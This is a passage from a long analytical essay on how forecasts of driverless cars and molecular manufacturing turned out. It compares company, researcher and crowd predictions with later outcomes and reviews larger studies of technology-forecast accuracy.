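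Musk's forecasts for 2025 were also too optimistic, but by less than before. In October he said that Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. By November he was planning to double the fleet, which by Brooks's count would bring it to 60. Musk also wanted to expand to six more cities by the end of 2025, but Tesla reached none of them in time. Eleven months later it had driverless service in three of the six: Dallas, Houston and Miami. Someone who keeps predicting an event for next year will eventually be nearly right, and people who have started ignoring the forecasts may miss the event.

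### How much incentives explain

Companies had good reasons to give early dates. According to Brooks, many Tesla buyers paid for the self-driving software in advance because they expected their cars to soon earn money as taxis. Investors also pay for expectations. Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion, while the Alphabet division that includes it lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). That valuation depends on the service becoming far larger than it is.

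Yet people with the same incentives made quite different forecasts. In 2018 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said that cars able to drive in any condition without human help would never exist. Zoox said in 2022 that the necessary technology was 20 to 30 years away. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, predicted in 2014 that his son would never need a driving licence because automated cars would be everywhere by 2019. By 2019 he ran his own driverless-car company and had no less to gain from optimism, but he expected only hundreds or thousands of automated cars on the road by 2024. That was about right, since Waymo alone had 1,500 by May 2025. Five more years of trying to build the cars apparently improved his forecasting more than any change in his incentives did.

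Forecasts from people who weren't selling anything are a better test. Agrawal and colleagues reviewed the research literature more systematically than they reviewed company forecasts. Their search of four databases gave 2,421 results. They read 633 articles and reports in full and found 100 with a forecast for passenger cars. Most of these only repeated a date from elsewhere. They traced the dates to 67 original forecasts from 43 sources, mostly research organisations and government agencies.

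Excluding older plans for automated highways, the researchers expected automated cars a median of six years ahead, compared with four for companies. Companies might be expected to give earlier dates if money influenced them, but the gap is only two years, and the review found that no deployment date from either group had been met. If incentives were the main problem, the researchers should have done much better.

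The comparison is rough because more of the research forecasts are about level 5, with a median of 13 years to commercial availability, against five years for level 4. The researchers were also not fully independent of the companies. Most papers repeat other people's dates, so they can easily pass on the industry's optimism even if none of the researchers own shares in it. Agrawal and colleagues suggest a further cause, that outsiders lacked recent data on the technology and extrapolated from the spread of earlier inventions.

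The research forecasts for level 4 suggest some optimism that had little to do with money. At the median, they put commercial availability five years away but the technology itself 6.5 years away, even though cars can't go on sale before they work. This may be chance, because the figures come from different papers and the longer one rests on only two forecasts. But the reviewers think that people who gave only a commercial date may have skipped over the technical question.

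Most forecasts of market share in the literature expected automated cars to make up between 10% and 25% of all vehicles by 2030, so they are not due yet. The United States has about 260 million cars, so even a tenth would be 26 million, nearly 7,000 times the size of Waymo's fleet in May 2026. These forecasts will probably miss by a wider margin than most of the companies' forecasts did, unless a software update turns millions of existing private cars into driverless ones, as Tesla has long promised its customers.

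### What the crowds expected

Researchers at the Wharton business school ran two public forecasting tournaments with Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting. Participants competed for points by forecasting the answers to precise questions. The first tournament, in 2016, drew 1,530 forecasters and had 13 questions, four of them on driverless cars, as Kapoor and MacDuffie (2017) report in *Good Judgment "Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations" Challenge*. The second ran from July 2017 to August 2018, with nearly 1,600 forecasters and 17 questions, eight of them on driverless cars. Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde describe it in a later report of the same name.

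In 2016 the crowd's first guesses were too cautious on two of the four driverless-car questions. It doubted for about six weeks that any state would pass a law allowing automated cars that year, and California passed one in September. It also expected Tesla not to release software that could take a motorway exit before 2017, but changed its forecast when Musk announced that the update was a week or two away. The crowd was right on the other two questions. For example, it thought Google would probably not announce public testing before 2017, and Google announced it in April 2017.

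In the second tournament, the crowd began optimistic on six of the eight questions and became more pessimistic on five of those over time. It gave a 70% chance that General Motors would test an automated car in New York City by April 2018, which didn't happen. In January 2018 it was 90% sure that California would receive fewer than ten reports of accidents involving automated cars in the first half of the year, but the state received 26.

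The question closest to the subject of this history asked whether Waymo would launch a driverless service open to the public before July 2018. The crowd's forecast started at about 75%, fell to 15%, and was still at 15% when the organisers ruled in March that the answer was yes. Their generous criteria included a programme for selected early riders and allowed an employee on board, as long as the employee wasn't in the driver's seat. Under those rules the 15% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.72. If the question had required a service that anyone could ride, the same forecast would have scored 0.02, because such a service was still more than two years away. The crowd may have understood what Waymo was doing and misjudged only the rules.

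The overall scores are less informative about driverless cars because they include questions on electric ones. Good Judgment adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every possible answer, so its scores on yes-or-no questions are double those from the simpler formula, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5. In the first tournament, the ten best forecasters scored between 0.08 and 0.59. Nine of the ten median scores listed beside theirs were above 0.5, so the typical participant seems to have done worse than someone who always said 50%. In the second tournament, the top ten scored between 0.13 and 0.36, against medians of 0.34 to 0.43, but 0.5 is no longer the right baseline because many of the questions had several possible answers.

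Some of the skill was probably real. Three of the second tournament's top ten had also made the top ten in the first, although only 9% of the participants had taken part before. But none of the questions were about events more than about a year away. The skill of predicting whether a bill will pass by December may not be the skill someone needed in 2016 to predict when robotaxis would be common.

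### Rodney Brooks's predictions

Brooks, who has worked in robotics for fifty years, published predictions with dates attached on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every New Year since. He also kept a chart of 20 predictions by executives, mostly from 2017. By the start of 2026, 18 of the 20 had come due, and he reported that none of those 18 had come true, even late.

This is stronger evidence than the usual list of famous failures, because he chose the predictions before anyone knew the outcomes. But he chose them to illustrate hype, so they are probably bolder than the industry's average forecast. They are also largely forecasts of the same event, so 18 misses are not much stronger evidence than a few.

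Brooks's own predictions mostly take the form "no earlier than" a given date. The table scores the ones about taxis twice, once on the ordinary reading, that people can hire a car with no driver in it, and once on Brooks's reading, which also requires that no person helps the car from a distance.

| Prediction, January 2018 | No earlier than | Ordinary reading | Brooks's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
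| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Wrong by months (Phoenix, October 2020) | Not yet happened |
| The same with free choice of pick-up and drop-off, in a limited area | 2032 | Wrong by about eight years (San Francisco, 2024) | Not yet happened |
| Services in 10 major US cities, using cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | Right (2026, if the shared use is ignored) | Not yet happened |
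| Services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Open | Open |
| Service on every street of Greenwich Village in New York and Cambridgeport in Massachusetts | 2035 | Open | Open |

A forecast of "no earlier than 2025" is wrong if the event happens in 2024, but right if it happens in 2026, in 2060 or never. A sceptic could therefore get a perfect record by giving 2100 for every prediction. Brooks also gave a latest date for only one of his driverless-car predictions, that between 2027 and 2031 a major city would ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area. This makes it hard to say how well calibrated he was, though his date for ten cities was impressively close for a forecast made eight years earlier.

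His date for 50 cities will probably hold too, but by a smaller margin than he expected. In January 2026 he wrote that Waymo would have to double its cities that year and then quintuple them in 2027 to prove him wrong. Waymo nearly tripled them in 2026, from 5 to 14. At the same growth rate, it would reach about 39 in 2027.

### What counts as driverless

The 2032 prediction is the disputed one. In January 2025 Brooks granted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He still doesn't count it, because people in a control centre can help the cars. He says that when he made the prediction, a self-driving car meant one that needed no human input once it knew where to go. Much of the appeal was that a taxi with no driver should be far cheaper to run. Remote staff reduce that saving, as do the helpers Waymo pays about $20 a time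 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

He also suspects that the cars often need help. The companies don't publish the rate, but he writes that people believe it is once every few miles. The Californian data now provide a partial check. They show 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, which Hubbard calculates as 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles. The count leaves out any advice a car gets without stopping.

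Waymo's staffing puts a rough upper limit on how often its cars can ask for help. With about 70 assistants on duty for four million miles a week, each assistant covers about 340 miles of driving an hour. If the cars asked for help every three miles, each assistant would have to handle a request every 32 seconds. That is just about possible if most requests take one click, but a much lower rate seems more likely.

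Brooks appears to have changed his test. In 2018 he predicted a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even if only in a restricted area, and noted beside the prediction that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do this. He didn't mention remote help in either place. He added a condition excluding it to his scorecard in January 2024, after Cruise admitted that people had been intervening a few percent of the time. SAE International's standard allows a car to take remote advice at level 4, although SAE made this explicit only in 2021. The new condition keeps Brooks's own 2032 date from being proved wrong, and it lets him say that none of the executives' predictions has come true, even late.

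His view has some merit. He applies the same rule to himself and to the executives, and the companies were happy to let the public think that no people were involved. Remote staff also matter if the point of a forecast was to save labour. But the numbers support him only weakly, since 70 assistants for 3,000 cars is about one for every 43 cars, far fewer than one driver per car.

His better argument relies on a condition in his original prediction, that riders can freely choose where they are picked up and dropped off. After two dozen rides in 2025, he complained that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house. Waymo does fall short of the condition, but the shortfall is small for justifying an eight-year difference. As he worded it in 2018, the 2032 prediction was wrong.

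Brooks has since been too pessimistic again. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was years away from any realistic deployment of a taxi without a steering wheel, and that he wouldn't be surprised if it never happened. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, was carrying passengers in Austin that September. Musk's history of broken promises gave Brooks good reason to be dismissive, but it was better evidence about how far to trust Musk's promises than about what Tesla could build.

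### Errors compared by event

The pattern is easier to see when the forecasts are grouped by what they predicted rather than by who made them. The ratios below use the ordinary reading of "driverless". Several are lower bounds because the predicted event still hasn't happened, and most of the starting dates are known only to the year.

| Event | Forecast | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless rides open to anyone in one area (Phoenix, October 2020) | Google, 2012 | About 1.9 |
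| | Ford, 2015 | About 1 |
| Free choice of pick-up in a major city (San Francisco, June 2024) | Brooks, 2018 | Below 0.5 |
| Robotaxis in ten cities (2026) | Christiano, 2016 | About 1.4 |
| Automated cars everywhere | Google, 2014 | At least 2.3 |
| A million Waymo rides a day | Waymo, 2018 | At least 1.8 |
| A car that can drive anywhere | Tesla, 2017 | At least 4.5 |

Brooks's ratio is an upper limit, because his date was the earliest he thought possible and his middle guess must have been later. The crowd doesn't appear because its questions covered months rather than years. Its initial forecasts were too cautious in 2016 and mostly too hopeful in 2017 and 2018.

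Optimists' forecasts of a first service in a limited area were either right or a few years too early, while the leading sceptic's was years too late. For anything on the scale of a country, every optimist whose date has passed was badly wrong, and the sceptic's dates have held so far. Companies gave the earliest dates, but researchers with less to gain also gave dates that were too early. The accuracy of a forecast depended mostly on how much of the world the car had to cope with. Ford's chief executive and Google's engineers were looking at the same technology in 2014 and 2015, but only one of them limited the forecast to "pre-defined areas".

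## How forecasts of molecular manufacturing turned out

Some forecasts of driverless cars came true, at least on a generous reading, and most of the others can be compared with a real service. Nobody has built an assembler or a desktop molecular factory, so every forecast of one that has come due was too early. The reasons for these errors are more interesting than the scores, because the leading forecaster had detailed physics to support his case and said openly that he couldn't derive a date from it.

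### Five experts in 1995

In 1995 the magazine *Wired* asked five experts to predict when several milestones in nanotechnology would be reached. They were the chemists Robert Birge and Richard Smalley, the materials scientist Donald Brenner, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, and Drexler. Their predicted dates for an assembler averaged 2011.

| Expert | Date for an assembler | Years ahead | Slippage ratio by the end of 2026 |
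|---|---|---|---|
| Smalley | 2000 | 5 | At least 6.2 |
| Birge | 2005 | 10 | At least 3.1 |
| Hall | 2010 | 15 | At least 2.0 |
| Drexler | 2015 | 20 | At least 1.5 |
| Brenner | 2025 | 30 | At least 1.0 |

All five dates have passed. The median ratio is at least 2.0 and will keep rising. If the first assembler arrives in 2045, the median will be 3.3. Brenner's forecast could still prove fairly accurate, since an assembler in 2030 would give it a ratio below 1.2. Like the car makers' promises, the five forecasts count as little more than one miss.

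Smalley gave the earliest date, but eight years later he insisted that an assembler could never work. He may have changed his mind. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two men to readers of a chemistry magazine. In the letters, Smalley recalled that *Engines of Creation* had fascinated him in 1991 and led him to start working in nanotechnology. He may also have meant something different by "assembler" in 1995, since a chemist might use the word for any designed catalyst that joins molecules in a chosen way.

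Drexler's own short definition allows for that. In the same letters, he described assemblers as devices that guide chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. A scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a very sharp tip over a surface and can push single atoms around, arguably does this. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the US nanotechnology programme, mentions an experiment from 2000 in which researchers used such a microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. If the microscope counts as an assembler, Smalley's date was exactly right. But an assembler in this sense is a laboratory instrument that handles one molecule at a time, and nobody would have expected that to transform manufacturing.

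The panel also predicted when there would be a first commercial product, a nanocomputer, the repair of living cells and a law on nanotechnology. Whether these predictions count as correct depends at least as much on how the scorer interprets each event as on the year the expert gave.

| Event | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial product | Sunscreens, paints and stain-repellent clothing, on sale by 2003 | Something that molecular machines built: not yet |
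| Nanocomputer | Chips with wires 90 nanometres wide, in mass production by 2006 | A computer with molecule-sized working parts: not yet |
| Cell repair | Gene-editing treatments, first approved in 2023 | Machines that enter cells and mend them: not yet |
| Law | The US research act of December 2003 | Rules for molecular manufacturing: not yet |

Whether a forecast of a commercial product came true depends on what counts as nanotechnology. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* uses "incremental" for work such as improved materials and "evolutionary" for small working devices, such as capsules that release a drug on demand. It calls Drexler's vision "radical" nanotechnology. A 1995 forecast of a product within ten years came true if coatings count, but not if the product had to be made by an assembler. A forecast of legislation is similarly hard to judge, because the 2003 act funded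 research but did not regulate any machine.

### Drexler's other dates, and Kurzweil's

In *Engines of Creation at 40*, Ventura (2026) defends Drexler against the charge of missing a deadline. He points out that in 1991 Drexler and two co-authors asked when molecular nanotechnology would arrive and answered, "No one knows." That was a good answer, but Drexler didn't stick to it.

The roboticist Hans Moravec reviewed *Engines of Creation* soon after it appeared in 1986. He reported that Drexler expected these developments in under fifty years, and agreed with him. The fifty years end in 2036. At a hearing in 1992, Senator Al Gore asked Drexler what advances to expect by 2010 if the field received as much support as biotechnology had. Drexler said his usual answer was that fifteen years "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications. Fifteen years from the hearing was 2007, which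 gives a slippage ratio of at least 2.2. That score is doubtful, though, because even an event with a 20% chance wouldn't be surprising. Drexler's middle guess may have been well over fifteen years.

A year later he was more definite. Elon University's database of old predictions records his statement in *Wired* that trends in miniaturization pointed to "remarkable results around 2015". He predicted that devices would shrink to the size of molecules and that a million 1993 supercomputers would fit in a pocket. A phone sold in 2015 could match perhaps a few of those supercomputers, so he was off by a factor of at least 100,000 or so. He was right about the direction, which is probably why such a forecast is easy to remember as prescient.

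Drexler's dates for molecular manufacturing stayed fairly steady. He gave roughly 2007, 2015 and 2015 in three successive statements, whereas Musk nearly always said driverless cars were a year or two away. Readers could therefore tell when Drexler's forecasts had failed.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a slightly later date. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), he predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty, disease and pollution. In his 2005 book he went further, predicting that manufacturing devices in the 2020s would be able to make "almost any physical product" from cheap raw materials and information (quoted in Ball, *Techno-pipe dreams*). On a generous reading, the forecast has three years left, but it will almost certainly fail because the best laboratory work in 2026 builds structures of a few dozen atoms at most.

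### The trillion-dollar market

Government forecasts concerned nanotechnology in the broad sense, though officials often described it in Drexler's terms. When President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, he spoke of molecular computers the size of a teardrop with the power of the fastest supercomputers. He gave no date, so his forecast can't be scored. In 2002, a US standards agency projected a nanotechnology market "exceeding $1 trillion by 2015", according to *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, an essay by someone who took a degree in the subject. In a 2006 preface to *Engines of Creation*, Drexler remembered the official forecast of the early 2000s as a trillion dollars within ten years, which would put the deadline several years before 2015.

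Whether the market reached a trillion dollars depends on what the total includes. A television may contain a thin layer of quantum dots, which are nanocrystals whose colour depends on their size. An analyst could count the price of the crystals, the screen or the whole television. The choice matters even more for chips. Sales probably passed a trillion dollars well before 2015 if the total includes the full price of every phone and computer with nanometre-scale parts, but were probably far lower if it includes only the nanoscale ingredients. The headline figure came with no rule for what to count, which made it a poor forecast. Sales of goods made by molecular manufacturing were zero by any of these methods.

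The broad field did deliver things people use. The same essay lists quantum dots in televisions, ever smaller chips, and the fatty nanoparticles that carry the mRNA in Covid vaccines. It also notes that the makers mostly stopped calling these products "nanotechnology". The field's successes can therefore be much harder to notice than the failure of the assembler forecasts.

### A possible design and a scheduled project

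Before Drexler gave Gore his estimate of fifteen years, he told him that this kind of question was one of the hardest to answer. He said he knew how to calculate the behaviour of molecular machinery, but not how fast a research programme would progress when it had a series of challenges to overcome.

Checking whether a design would work takes different information from predicting when someone will build it. To check the design of a bearing a few nanometres across, an engineer uses known physics to work out whether its atoms will stay in place and how much friction it will have. The answer doesn't depend on when, or whether, anyone makes the bearing. To predict when someone will make it, the engineer needs to know the steps between today's tools and the bearing, how long each step will take, and roughly how many attempts will fail. If nobody knows how to do one of the steps, the engineer can't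 add up the times, however well people understand the bearing.

Drexler and his co-authors had come close to admitting this in 1991. In Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, a chapter of their book, they argued that the science of forty years earlier was enough to conceive and analyse molecular nanotechnology, though not to build it. If so, people could have checked the designs in about 1950, and being able to check them is evidently very little help in predicting when anyone will build them.

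The designs were persuasive. According to EFF's *Nanotech Engines of Hyperbole*, a 1993 magazine article, simulations showed the structures were stable, and sceptical chemists had to admit the bearings and gears would work if someone could push the atoms into place. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who developed many of the designs, thought computer scientists found assemblers easy to accept because "You can do it on a computer" (MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld*, 1999). He conceded that chemists and physicists would take longer to convince.

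The Harvard chemist George Whitesides was slow to agree, and for good reason. He complained that "assembler" was only a name for something nobody knew how to do, and compared the talk about products to discussing car production in a world with no lathes, drill presses or welders. He answered "Maybe" when asked whether the devices would work if people could build them, so he was criticizing the schedule more than the physics.

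### Smalley's objections and the chemistry since

Smalley made the stronger claim that assemblers were physically impossible. His first argument, from 2001, was that an assembler would need several tiny manipulators, or "fingers," at once to control a reaction atom by atom. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space where the reaction happens. They would also be too sticky to release the atom they were carrying, because it would bond to them.

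Drexler replied in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that make proteins in cells, bring reactive molecules together without gripping every atom. They don't need to grip each one because the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours.

Smalley then changed his objection. If assemblers worked like enzymes, he wrote, they would need water, and chemistry in water couldn't make silicon crystals, steel, or most other materials that modern technology depends on. Drexler answered that his factories contained no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. He expected a million or more steps a second, with the reliability of a computer's switches.

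Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. He accepted that a robot arm could push two molecules together and make them react, but said the reaction would usually be the wrong one. He had never seen a convincing case that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably this way.

Experiments published in 2026 let people check parts of this argument. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, built small carbon structures by mechanical positioning. They in effect used a scanning tunnelling microscope upside down. The tools were tall molecules standing on a silicon surface, each with a pair of carbon atoms at its top, and the building site was a flat silicon chip above them.

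The procedure started with a chip covered in hydrogen. The researchers removed two hydrogen atoms to create a reactive spot and stripped a protective iodine atom from one of the tools. They then switched off the voltage and lowered the chip towards the tool, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper on each attempt. When the chip came close enough, the tool's carbon pair bonded to the silicon. As the chip moved away, the bond between the carbon and the tool broke, and the carbon stayed on the chip.

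This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team repeated it to arrange nine carbon pairs in an X, and made chains of four carbon atoms by attaching more pairs to ones already in place.

The results go against Smalley on two points. The reactions happened in a vacuum at 4 kelvin (−269 °C), with no liquid and nothing like an enzyme, and the tools released the carbon. Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) explains that the company avoided the sticky-finger problem by building the carbon into the tool, so the tool doesn't have to pick anything up.

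His argument about unwanted reactions holds up better. In companion experiments, Blue, Morin and colleagues pressed the same kind of tool against silicon with no hydrogen on it (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, 2026). The carbon transferred in only 107 of 197 attempts, and the tool often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. Simply pushing molecules together does give the wrong result much of the time. But Drexler had said that such cases called for different conditions, and preparing the surface first raised the success rate from 54% to 93%.

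The team also learned to control the opposite reaction. They replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened the tool's legs, then removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. With so few attempts, the true failure rate could still be nearly 2%.

All this adds only a few reactions to the list of those that work, so Smalley could still be right that the list is short. He was wrong to conclude that the whole approach couldn't work. In his opening letter, Drexler had quoted a remark by Smalley that describes both men fairly well: scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, and those who call it impossible are probably wrong.

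The experiments also show that even the part Drexler could calculate is hard. Simple estimates put the bond that had to break at 5.20 electronvolts and the new bond at 5.14, so the carbon should, if anything, have stayed on the tool. Cowie and colleagues found by experiment that it usually moves across. Damian Allis, a chemist on the team, wrote that he had worked on the theory for more than 22 years before he could report such a result. Four of the five forecasts from 1995 predicted an assembler in less time than that.

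### The verdict of 2006

Drexler ended both his letters to Smalley by calling for an independent scientific review. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, provided a short one three years later. Its committee had to judge whether molecular self-assembly could make materials and devices. Self-assembly means that molecules in a fluid settle into a structure by themselves, as water does when it forms ice crystals. The committee held a workshop in February 2005 and chose to consider the broader question of molecular manufacturing as well.

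The committee found no physical law that would prevent molecular manufacturing. It concluded that the technical arguments used accepted scientific knowledge but described devices that researchers could model on a computer and not yet build. Showing that a structure would be stable "does not tell one how to build it", the committee wrote, and the arguments did not yet amount to a research plan. It also judged that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such systems, or the best line of research for developing them.

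Drexler had drawn much the same distinction for Gore, and the verdict holds up well. The committee compared his work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets in space and with studies of the space elevator, a cable reaching from the ground into orbit. The first satellite went up 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, and nobody has built a space elevator. The calculations were respectable in both cases, but neither would have helped anyone set a date.

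Errors were one of the committee's main worries. Self-assembly has no way of correcting mistakes, so the chance that something has gone wrong grows with every added part. Errors also compound in the company's work in Ottawa. Its most complicated sequence took four steps, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%. Multiplied together, these give about a 70% chance that all four steps succeed. If every step had a 93% chance of success, a ten-step structure would succeed about half the time and a 100-step structure about once in a thousand attempts. Blue and colleagues removed stray silicon atoms in what they call a preliminary form of error correction, but a factory would need to correct errors routinely.

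Scale is another obstacle. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A single device placing two atoms at a time, at Drexler's rate of a million steps a second, would take roughly 800 million years to place them all. Molecular manufacturing would therefore need self-copying assemblers or a factory full of devices. Building either would take much more than an accurate tool, which is another reason why a laboratory success can't tell us when such a factory will exist.

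The committee recommended funding experiments that connect to the theoretical models and guide a long-term vision. Drexler's supporters took this as encouragement, and the Foresight Institute ran the headline *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. The headline is a fair reading of the recommendation, but it leaves out how little confidence the committee had in anyone's predictions.

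### Nothing to sell on the way

Makers of ordinary chips could pay for small improvements by selling each one, because customers bought chips that were better than last year's even if they fell short of the final goal. In 2006 these companies made wires 90 nanometres wide in their newest factories, were already equipping factories for 65 nanometres, and were developing processes for 45 and 32.

A half-finished assembler is worth almost nothing to a customer. One that can place a few hundred atoms at 4 kelvin may interest people who build quantum devices, but it won't compete with existing ways of making rocket engines. Someone therefore has to pay for decades of work before the main product exists. Driverless cars are an intermediate case, because car makers could sell driver assistance while they worked on full autonomy.

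This probably explains much of what happened to the word "nanotechnology". Researchers who used chemistry to make better particles and coatings had something to sell or publish after a few years, so they attracted the money and talent. It might also explain the forecasters' optimism, if they had in mind technologies such as chips, whose steady progress depended on steady sales. Drexler's 1993 forecast for 2015 started from such a trend.

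### Whether diverted funding caused the miss

Hall, whose forecast on the *Wired* panel was 2010, later blamed the delay on public funding. In his account, excitement about Drexler's ideas brought in government money, and established scientists found it easier to win that money by discrediting molecular manufacturing than by making progress on it. A book review on Fourmilab makes a similar accusation and adds that the recipients of the money redefined "nanotechnology" to suit their own projects.

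Parts of this are true. By the highest estimate, the US programme has spent a little over $45 billion since 2001, and hardly any of it went towards assemblers. Smalley was a leading advocate of the programme, and Baum reports that Smalley thought talk of the dangers threatened public support for the field. This gave him a motive for calling assemblers impossible. Drexler complained in his letters that the belief that assemblers were impossible had held back progress in the United States.

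But the programme began in 2001, so it can't have stopped an assembler from arriving in 2000, as the earliest forecasts had it, and it had little time to stop one due in 2005. Nor had the government been turning Drexler away before then. In a 1998 speech he joked that he had never had a federal grant refused, because he hadn't applied for any.

Some private investors funded the work instead. In 1999 a start-up called Zyvex planned to build Drexler's assembler, and it did not need a committee of chemists to approve its funding. The Ottawa company has money from the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government, and its researchers include Merkle and Robert Freitas, two of the best-known advocates of the idea. So far they can place carbon pairs one at a time. More money earlier might have produced that result years sooner, but it is very unlikely to have produced a factory by 2010.

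Drexler's admirers have also tended to move away from his designs when free to choose. *Nanotechnology* (1995) is an online notebook entry whose author found *Engines of Creation* convincing in about 1990. In a reflection added in July 2026, the author writes that molecular technology has not developed along Drexler's lines, and not because people were too dumb or hidebound to understand him. Even those he inspired ended up with projects that were closer to chemistry than to machinery, which the author describes as "more wet, stochastic and dirty".

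Hall's argument also relies on the step that the 2006 committee refused to take. In *Nanotechnology's spring*, published in Works in Progress, he insists that completely standard physics and chemistry allow the machines to work. If he is right, people can build them eventually, but it doesn't follow that they should have done so by 2010. Without that second claim, the absence of an assembler doesn't need to be explained by a lack of funding. Lack of money probably made the wait longer, but it is a poor explanation for the size of the error, because the forecasters had no good estimate of how long the work would take even with full funding.

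### The state of the field at the end of 2026

Researchers could already move single atoms in 1989, when two of them at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. The work took 22 hours at 4 kelvin. The X that the Ottawa team drew in 2026 has only 18 carbon atoms, but strong chemical bonds hold it together, whereas the xenon atoms just rested on the surface.

Atomic precision has also reached lithography, the method of making patterns on chips. In the 1990s a group at the University of Illinois learned to cover silicon with a single layer of hydrogen and remove chosen atoms with a microscope tip. Scientists in Australia later used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. In 2006 the National Research Council calculated that if the smallest feature in mass production kept halving every five years, factories would work at the scale of atoms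 in about 40 years, or around 2046. Eight halvings would take features from 90 nanometres to 0.35, roughly the spacing of atoms in silicon. The council warned that the trend might not last, and its estimate applied to flat patterns on chips, not to machines that build things.

In September 2026, AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* reported that Oak Ridge National Laboratory had developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. The system could remove much of the human labour that made the IBM letters so slow, though it doesn't by itself add any reactions to Smalley's short list.

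The most progress may have come on the route Drexler proposed first. His 1981 paper suggested designing new proteins and using them to build the first molecular machines. AI can now predict how a protein will fold and design new ones, as Ventura notes, and chemists can fold DNA into programmed shapes. Open Philanthropy calls these the "soft" pathways and calls moving atoms with a microscope the "hard" pathway. It reports that people disagree about which approach is more promising and lists Drexler among those who favour the soft one.

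A soft machine could satisfy a loosely worded forecast without leading to the factory Drexler described. In *The slow road to digital matter*, the physicist Richard Jones, another supporter of the soft route, writes, for example, that the particles that deliver mRNA vaccines work by analogy with cell biology and are not Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. Nobody has shown whether designed proteins can build machines out of harder materials.

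The hard route has a similar gap. Chemists still make CBN's molecular tools by ordinary synthesis, and each tool is used up in placing one pair of carbon atoms.

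## How forecasts of other promoted technologies turned out

Driverless cars and molecular manufacturing are famous examples of hype, so their missed dates may not be typical. Researchers have run a better test by scoring every forecast they could check in sets of old documents.

### Large collections of forecasts

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) scored a large set of technology forecasts for the US Defense Department. They counted a forecast as successful if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the predicted wait, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years either way. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded by that rule, but only 14% of longer ones did.

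Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to give a date that was too late as one that was too early. If so, the one-sided errors in forecasts of driverless cars and assemblers are unusual. More surprisingly, forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest, a result the researchers couldn't explain from their data.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) describes the larger study that Muehlhauser commissioned. The team found 761 checkable forecasts in 16 documents from 1964 to 2000. They determined the outcomes of 435 and analysed 423, after dropping 12 with errors of more than 23 years. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37%) succeeded under the same 30% rule, compared with an estimated 21% for random guesses.

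In this study, longer-range forecasts were no less accurate. The success rate was 34% for forecasts ten years ahead and 37% for those more than twenty years ahead. These rates are hard to reconcile with the 14% from the earlier study, though Open Philanthropy chose the documents partly for their analytical rigour, which may have raised the rates. The 30% rule also favours long forecasts, since a thirty-year forecast can miss by nine years and still count as a success.

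Mullins agrees with Fye and colleagues that forecast dates are equally likely to be too early or too late, but this finding covers only the 236 of 423 forecasts whose events had happened. Of those, 152 succeeded, which leaves 84 misses, perhaps 42 too early and 42 too late. The other 187 forecasts had not come true. Some of these, such as forecasts that something would stay the same, can never be given a date. But if even half were of events that had yet to happen, forecasters dated roughly 135 events too early and 42 too late, a ratio of about three to one.

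Only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts in Mullins's sample, nearly all from one 1964 report, had come true at all. Those 19 came true about six years before the predicted date on average, so the experts look pessimistic if we count only the events that happened.

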